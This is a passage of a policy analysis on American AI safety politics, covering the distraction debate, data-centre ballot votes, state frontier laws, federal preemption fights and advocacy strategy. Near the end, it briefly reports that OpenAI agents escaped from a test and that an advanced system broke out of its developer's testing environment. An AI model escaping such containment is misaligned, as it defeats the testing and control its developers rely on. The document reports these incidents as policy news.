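Five of the six changes are positive. The exception is awkward for the paper's title, because a fall of 0.42 points is what the critics would predict and it only just misses the usual 5% threshold. But the larger third study did not reproduce it. That study's estimate of +0.11, with an unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45, implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% range runs from roughly

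0.11 − 0.29 = −0.18 to 0.11 + 0.29 = +0.40.

A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range. It is probably due to chance, although the second study was the only one with British participants.

The experiments therefore give little support to the distraction charge as a claim about public opinion. They give only slightly more support to the opposite claim, that worry about one risk spreads to others, because the one clearly positive result faded when the researchers repeated the experiment. All the groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extreme ones, and more likely to do so.

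Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on the public and report that warnings of extinction mobilised people less than messages about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for campaign and advocacy bodies, so they have a professional interest in messaging. Still, their result suggests that extinction warnings are unlikely to be crowding out public concern about other issues.

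### Ratings and office hours

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every risk highly, but officials have limited time, money and staff. A committee chair with three free hearing days can't hold nine hearings, and a civil rights lawyer whose agency moves her to frontier models stops working on discrimination cases. The critics' complaint was mostly about officials, and nobody has run a comparable test on them.

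When the total number of witnesses grows, a risk can also lose share while more witnesses speak about it. Suppose half of the 18 congressional witnesses in 2022 had spoken about discrimination, and a tenth of the 131 in 2023 (both shares are invented). Discrimination's share would have fallen by four-fifths, but the number of witnesses speaking about it would have risen from 9 to 13. A critic could describe the same hearings as crowding out, and a defender as growth.

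The limited indirect evidence mostly counts against the charge. California passed the best-known law on extreme risks, SB 53, in a year when it enacted 20 AI laws, including rules on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes. But California has a large professional legislature, which may be able to handle many subjects at once. The 2025 changes in Washington are stronger evidence. When NIST told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from their expected skills, it told them to drop "AI fairness" too. If the two subjects were competing for one place on the agenda, the decline of one should have helped the other.

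Discrimination did lose ground in the states, but apparently for other reasons. In May 2024 Colorado adopted a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, housing and medical care. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) recounts that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations about its effect on innovation. Legislators postponed the main duties in 2025 and then replaced the law with a narrower one. Texas began with a similar bill and removed most of the private-sector obligations before passing it. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) found that such broad bills had become even rarer by 2026, as states turned to separate measures for separate harms. The recorded objection in Colorado, the burden on innovation, looks like ordinary resistance to regulation that would have existed without any talk of extinction.

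### How the rival camps describe the danger

What each camp offers officials may be part of the explanation. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one manifesto from each of three camps. It uses a 2025 text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to represent people who fear extinction, a 2023 text by the investor Marc Andreessen for those who want faster progress, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) for critics of present harms.

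MIRI sees everyone as a potential victim and proposes an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly, with an "off switch" ready. Andreessen considers stagnation the real danger and regulators part of the problem. DAIR writes about marginalised communities that technology already harms, and defends their right to refuse a system even if it works.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat AI's course as more or less fixed, which leaves politicians with fewer options. This description fits DAIR poorly, because Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves interpret DAIR as believing that people can reshape or reject AI. Three texts are a small sample, and MIRI is more pessimistic than most researchers who worry about extreme risks. They cite a larger study of 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act, which also found that groups framed their concerns in distinct and often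 conflicting ways. This evidence does not show that any official read the manifestos or changed anything because of them.

Both camps may have found legislators hard to satisfy because state legislators can make it a crime to publish a fake nude photograph of a classmate, but can't arrange a global halt to AI research or redistribute power over technology.

### What makes a risk easy to take up

A risk is easier to put on an agenda if it has a visible victim, someone is clearly responsible, and a remedy is ready. It also helps if the risk threatens something the government already wants to protect, such as national security or children. These conditions resemble Birkland's definable community of victims and Kingdon's criteria for proposals that survive, but they are a rule of thumb and nobody has tested them on AI. The table applies them to five risks in the United States, and the judgments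 in its middle columns are debatable.

| Risk | Visible victim | Responsible party | Ready remedy | Fit with existing priorities | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Hardly any before July 2026 | A few developers | Safety reports, audits, shutdown powers | Security | Laws in three states, several federal bills |
| Biological misuse | None | Attacker and developer | Model testing, safeguards | Security | Secure place in testing, few laws of its own |
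| Discrimination | Yes, but often unaware of it | Split between developer and user | Audits and appeals, both disputed | Poor under Trump | Broad Colorado law replaced |
| Sexual deepfakes and harm to children | Yes | Creator, platform or chatbot company | Bans, removal orders, parental controls | Child protection | Federal deepfake law and many state laws |
| Data centres | Yes, neighbours and bill payers | Named developer, local council | Zoning, power limits, moratoriums | Cost of living | State laws and local votes |

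Sexual deepfakes and harm to children meet every condition and have done best in legislation. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Legislators also turned to chatbots after widespread reports of a teenager's suicide linked to an AI companion. By mid-2026 several states required chatbot companies to have procedures for users who talk of harming themselves. Trump's order of December 2025 set out to challenge state AI laws but, as Stanford HAI notes, left child safety to the states. The administration evidently didn't want a fight over that issue.

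Discrimination has victims too, but they may never find out. A rejected applicant rarely learns that software ranked her low, and if she does, the employer and the developer can blame each other. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest made a good story because police had to tell him why they were holding him. Discrimination still gets some attention. Connecticut's law covers employment decisions, and in its 2026 forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for civil rights legislation.

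Biological misuse has no victim who can testify before a committee, and some advocates lost credibility by describing it too vividly too early. Its fit with national security seems to have made up for this. Both the British and the American institutes kept testing for biological dangers in their mandates when they dropped the word "safety" from their names, and the White House accord also includes it. But Crowell & Moring's summary of likely priorities doesn't give biological misuse a separate heading. It mostly comes up as part of measures on frontier models.

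Loss of control fits the rule least well. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed the frontier AI laws compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) before the July incidents gave the risk an identifiable victim. They may have needed only a short list of responsible companies and a fairly cheap remedy to act. California, for example, mainly requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Illinois went further and became the first state to require independent audits.

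The incidents do seem to have interested more politicians. In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits of AI systems that help build new ones.

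In 2026, the AI issue that brought people to the polls was data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. They had belonged to neither side of the earlier dispute between those who stressed extinction and those who stressed other AI risks. In 2023, when Deborah Raji listed the subjects that talk of extinction was displacing, she did not include data centres.

### What voters rejected in November

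National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states on 3 November. Voters chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before large projects are approved. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) counted 47.

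The measures dealt with electricity demand, the size of buildings, public consultation and the pace of approvals. A common version barred facilities above 25 megawatts. None of these rules depends on what the computers do, so such a limit would block a large data centre running harmless software but would not stop a dangerous model from being trained in the next county. In Ohio, which had the most measures, residents talked to WVXU about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and secretive officials (*Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio*, 2026).

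Local votes on data centres exaggerate national opposition, because places that hold such votes usually have an organised opposition already. The measure in Trenton, Ohio, passed with 80% and one in Perry with 87%. Opposition crosses party lines, but Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports a smaller majority in a statewide October poll, in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their communities.

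Exit polls are harder to interpret. In NBC's poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction would both have said yes, so the figure doesn't show whether none, some or all of these voters feared extreme risks. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, which suggests that concern about the buildings alone could account for most of NBC's result. For comparison, CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor.

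Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on a survey its writers ran in August, which asked 1,000 adults to explain their views on data centres in their own words. In response, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, while 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Some of that 13% may have been thinking of extreme risks, but they could also have meant deepfakes, lost jobs or a dislike of billionaires. Voters do connect AI with data centres, since CBS News found that people who think AI does more harm than good also oppose data centres nearby, but its poll doesn't show which harms they have in mind.

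Pollsters could easily fix this by asking about AI and data centres in separate questions, or by giving each wording to a random half of the sample. For now, politicians have the combined figure. Lau and colleagues cited the NBC poll when they wrote that voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. Even an ambiguous figure can shift the national mood, in Kingdon's sense, and help a bill on frontier models if enough politicians read it as such a mandate. The clearest early beneficiary was an energy bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it on 9 November, six days after the election.

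### A study that could settle the charge

To find out whether extreme risks crowded out other subjects, researchers would have to measure how officials used their limited time and resources. They could record hearing hours, staff assignments, budget lines and enforcement cases for each kind of risk, month by month from 2021 to 2026. They could then compare the records before and after the extinction statement of May 2023 and Coxon's resignation in September 2026, since no committee chose the timing of either event. If the critics are right, work on discrimination should have fallen below its earlier trend after each event, most of all in committees and agencies that handle both discrimination and extreme risks, and should have changed much less in offices that deal only with civil rights. If concern spreads from one risk to another, work on discrimination should have risen above its trend.

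Other events would blur the comparison, so an experiment would help. Researchers could adapt Schiff and Schiff's email study and send half of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators a briefing on extreme risks, and the other half a neutral introduction. A month later, every office would get an offer of a single further briefing, on discrimination, deepfakes, data centres or loss of control. Having to pick one would impose the scarcity that Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales lacked. If 5% of the offices in the neutral group chose discrimination, the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% probability would be about

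2.8 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 3,650) ≈ 1.4 percentage points.

A drop from 5% to 3.6% would therefore probably show up, and would be the first direct evidence of displacement. If both groups chose discrimination equally often, critics could still argue that displacement happens in budgets or enforcement, which an email is unlikely to affect, but they would need the monthly records to prove it.

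## Why some gains last and others are reversed

Between 2023 and 2026, American politicians dealt with AI safety through presidential orders, state laws and voluntary agreements, some of which were much easier to undo than others. President Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, while California's 2025 safety law has since influenced a federal bill. Legal form seems to explain part of the difference, because a president can cancel an order with a signature but a legislature has to vote to repeal a law. It can't explain all of it, because Colorado's legislature did vote to replace its AI law.

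### What became of seven measures

| Measure | Fixed by | Main requirement | What remained by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order (2023) | Presidential order | Developers report large training runs and safety tests | No duties, but later laws use its compute threshold |
| US AI Safety Institute (2023) | Commerce Department decision | None, as testing is voluntary | Still at work, but renamed |
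| Colorado AI Act (2024) | State law | Developers and users guard against algorithmic discrimination | A narrower replacement |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Nothing, since the governor vetoed it | Safety plans, shutdown controls, outside audits | Several parts, in later laws |
| SB 53, California (2025) | State law | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | The whole law |
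| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | State law | Much the same, with faster incident reports | The whole law |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | State law | Much the same, with independent audits | The whole law |

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents special powers over industry. The order required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty. But the 10²⁶ threshold survived in SB 53, a Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act, probably because companies and officials already knew the number.

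FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Trump's White House issued an order on 2 June 2026 asking companies for early access to their models. This also revived part of the earlier order's purpose, but the next president could cancel the new order just as easily. The AI Safety Institute is only a little more secure, because Congress has never formally authorised it.

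State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and face lawsuits from the state over severe harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a model's size and cost are a poor guide to its danger. He then asked a group of academics for advice. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, largely on their report. It dropped the shutdown and audit requirements, and Anthropic endorsed it.

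In New York, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after negotiating a text closer to California's. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Illinois then required independent audits, so part of the vetoed SB 1047 became law in another state within two years. This was possible because Wiener was still in office after the veto and other states could borrow from his bill. Biden's executive order did not last because, once he left office, nobody with the power to keep it wanted to.

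Colorado's law had the same legal protection as the other three and still lost its main duties. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Polis signed a replacement based on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said this removed "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The old law covered employers, landlords and lenders as well as AI developers, so it had far more potential opponents than a law that applies to a few frontier companies. The number of potential opponents seems to matter at least as much as legal form.

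### The fight over preemption

State laws last only as long as Congress and the courts allow, and technology companies have asked Congress to replace them with one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses and could drive some services out of some states. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

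The first attempt at preemption was the ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override a state law.

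If Butler is right, these measures are as fragile as Biden's order, but they can still discourage legislators. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop Republican voters from backing him. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

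In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered Congress a bargain in their draft Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification of safety claims, and would have frozen state laws on developing frontier models for three years. It would also have authorised the renamed AI Safety Institute in law and given it up to $100 million a year, ten times its budget. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), safety groups immediately attacked the freeze. A letter against it was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

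The two sponsors introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives its three tiers:

- Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its abilities and risks, and report serious safety incidents.
- Companies that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and have revenue above $50 million, must publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit.
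- Companies that have spent at least $10 billion, and have revenue above $5 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. In exchange, states could not impose new transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties on developers. The summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States could still protect children and regulate people who use AI.

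On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline with "floor preemption" instead, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. This may be hard to apply. A state law that requires incident reports within a day but no audits is stricter than the federal bill in one respect and weaker in another, and somebody would have to decide which law governs.

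### How AI began as a bipartisan subject

Jacobson and colleagues studied state legislatures from 2019 to 2022, before any of these frontier laws, to find out why legislators of both parties could agree about AI and what might divide them. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 legislators to take a survey. Only 129 offices replied, a rate of under 2%, though they came from 44 states. Republicans made up 65% of the respondents, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

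The parties largely agreed about the problem. Across both, 65% of respondents wanted to begin regulating AI rather than wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed about the remedy. Formal government regulation appealed to 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred looser oversight. With about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans in the sample, the margin of error on that 29-point gap is roughly

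1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 43 + 0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 84) ≈ 17 points.

The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Legislators who answer a survey about AI are also probably more interested in it than those who don't, and the calculation can't correct for that.

Jacobson and colleagues then examined four state laws, looking for four possible "partisan triggers": how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part, and which existing policy area they attach the issue to.

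Idaho's 2019 law concerned software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Its Republican sponsor first presented it partly as protection against racial bias, but opponents denied that the software was biased. He then argued only that the public should be able to see how the software worked, and dropped a requirement to show that it was free of bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release people without bail, also helped him. An industry threatened by AI can evidently persuade Republicans to support regulation.

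A stronger policy tool can divide a coalition, as happened in Illinois. In 2019 both parties supported a bill requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, and to get their consent. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race to the state. Although it contained no means of enforcement, a small group of Republicans voted against it.

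Witnesses made a visible difference in Colorado. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, six academics supported a bill to limit facial recognition, while police and other users were divided. Supporters had included schools as well as police in the bill, which made it harder to treat as another fight about policing. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for the facial recognition bill.

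Jacobson and colleagues argue that AI began as a bipartisan subject because neither party was identified with it and few lobbies had organised around it. In their view, agreement could end as legislators attach AI to older disputes such as racial justice, as companies coordinate their lobbying, or as mild measures give way to strict ones. They also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted a weak rule to prevent a stronger one and Democrats accepted it as a first step.

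The study covered only four bills, all of which passed, and none concerned extreme risks. Loss of control may be easier to keep bipartisan than discrimination, because it has no long history as one party's cause. But the move from SB 53's disclosure rules to audits and suspension orders is the kind of change that divided legislators in Illinois. It may also matter that Democrats control all three states with frontier laws, while the Republican bill in Utah failed.

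### The new Congress

Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and, if they hold 259 House seats, another 31 votes in the House. Trump's opposition therefore matters more than one would expect from the size of the majorities.

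Some Republicans are interested. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Three of the ten members who signed a September letter asking House leaders for AI legislation were Republicans, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has 29 founding members, eight of them Republicans. The group has grown, but all its Republicans together would make up only about a quarter of the number needed to override a veto.

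The caucus intends to endorse bills, put congressional offices in touch with experts, and brief members soon after an incident. It will also give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026). As an informal group, it can't send a bill to the floor.

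Committee chairs are protecting their power over AI policy. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together. According to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to "see the specifics" first. Bernie Sanders, another incoming chair, didn't immediately endorse the idea either. Cruz, who is about to lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, had not taken a position by then. In the House, Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel.

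The committee chairs have a reasonable case against a new panel, since their committees already have staff and bills and the panel would need months to catch up. But AI affects commerce, science, security and labour, and a bill can stall in each committee that claims part of it. The House, for example, sent the FRONTIER Act to both its science committee and Energy and Commerce.

### Take the deal or hold out

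Safety advocates disagree about whether they should have accepted something like the June draft. Those in favour think a modest federal law is worth the loss of some state powers. In *The Flood*, Leicht writes that the draft would have made the most ambitious state rules national and easier to enforce, though he concedes that it would probably have failed anyway. He is more worried that politicians who care about safety, but are willing to trade other things for it, will learn that new ideas get them attacked. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group linked to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht complains that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and ended with a vigil for dead children.

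Brad Carson, the group's president, called preemption a "generational mistake". Roll Call quotes him as saying that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling, although states had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. The 203 state lawmakers added that companies would use the clause to challenge other state measures in court. Fiefia would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objects to a long freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

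Leicht thinks the hold-outs are betting that public concern will keep improving the terms they are offered. The written terms have improved so far, from a broad three-year freeze in June to a limited clause by July and a floor by November. The advertisements may have contributed little to this, since the Hugging Face break-in and a Democratic landslide came in the same months. Obernolte had also not agreed to the latest version, so it may be further from becoming law than the earlier, worse text was.

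If Trump signed a federal law in 2027 that set minimum standards, it would show that holding out was right. Leicht's side would have the stronger case if Republicans blocked that law and the courts then struck down the state laws, or if a later Congress preempted those laws and put little in their place. If Congress did nothing while more states copied Illinois, the hold-outs would have lost national audits and suspension powers but kept a growing set of state rules. This last outcome is quite possible, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

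### Quiet expertise or public pressure

Another disagreement is about whom to persuade. In 2023 advocates mostly worked through experts who briefed senior politicians. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, Leicht argues that this worked, most notably with Sunak, because politicians knew they were ignorant about AI and did not yet associate the subject with one party. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and an aide could quickly find out which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Leicht saw no easy substitute for this approach. Voters supported safety rules in polls but ranked other issues far higher, neither party had adopted the cause, and the measures were too costly to pass quietly.

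He also warned advocates that "poisoned wins", including state laws and alliances with opponents of data centres, might tie AI safety to unpopular regulation. The state laws have turned out better than he feared. He later praised the federal draft, which he described as largely a national version of those laws.

People who still favour expertise can point to Jacobson and colleagues' survey, in which legislators from both parties ranked academics second among the groups they would listen to on AI's ethical and social effects. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on Congress to set up a commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent specialists that would produce a first report within six months. She cites the 9/11 inquiry, whose recommendations became law. The commission would give experts an official role, which may suit members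 of Congress who don't want to appear to be following an advocacy group.

Irreplaceable, a new campaign to halt all frontier AI development, is trying to mobilise the public instead. It has a budget of at least a million dollars and models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good laws (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). He expects opposition to regulation to "break dramatically" once it begins to give way. In a September poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an earlier poll in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

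These numbers show wide support for regulation but not for a halt, which is a stricter measure than any that divided the state legislatures. The two approaches may also depend on each other. Nat Purser, whose institute works on AI audits, a technical subject, told the Associated Press that she was more hopeful about a federal law than a year earlier, partly because the public had become more engaged.

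Votes in 2027 could help to show whether quiet expertise or public campaigning better explains lasting gains. Researchers could check whether the Republicans who come to support a safety bill represent districts where campaigners were active, or attended caucus briefings and sit on the relevant committees. Members choose their own briefings, and campaigners choose promising districts, so the researchers would need to compare each member's position before and after the briefings or campaign. A commission whose text passed with little public attention would be good evidence for quiet expertise. If Congress didn't act on the commission's report until large numbers of constituents called their members, campaigning would be the better explanation.

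### Preparing for the next crisis

Advocates also have to decide how much effort to put into preparing for events that may never happen. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by gabsherm that draws on Kingdon, argues that the content of a crisis law comes almost entirely from texts and relationships that existed before the crisis. After the financial collapse of 2008, Congress built its bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. A government commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020, and Congress drew on them for a 2022 law on incident reporting.

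Advocates should therefore have short proposals ready, circulate a clear account of the problem, and get to know the staff who draft bills long before they need their help. The post acknowledges an important difficulty with this advice, since the texts in all its examples came from inside government. Its examples are also all crises that produced laws.

The FRONTIER Act is a fairly direct test of this idea. Obernolte and Trahan published its main provisions seven weeks before they introduced the bill. By the time they introduced it, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test. In a press release from Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor, said that "just this week" an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that the bill was meant for such incidents. The sponsors had a text, supporters in both parties and a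 recent example, but the bill did not get a vote before the election.

Those who prefer steady work don't want to depend on a disaster. Leicht pointed out in 2025 that AI might go well until it went very badly, and the testing institutes he favours would be useful with or without a crisis. The state laws are better evidence for steady work. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois passed theirs without a major AI accident, after months of negotiating over details. Together they produced more binding rules than Congress did with several accidents to cite. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because it is easier to pass a law in a state legislature controlled by one party.

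If Congress passed a safety law in 2027 without a new incident, that would support the case for steady work. If an incident occurred and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's text within weeks, after months of inaction, the case for preparing legislation in advance would be much stronger. If Congress instead responded with a law that committee staff had drafted from scratch, that would suggest that advocates had prepared the wrong texts or given them to the wrong people.
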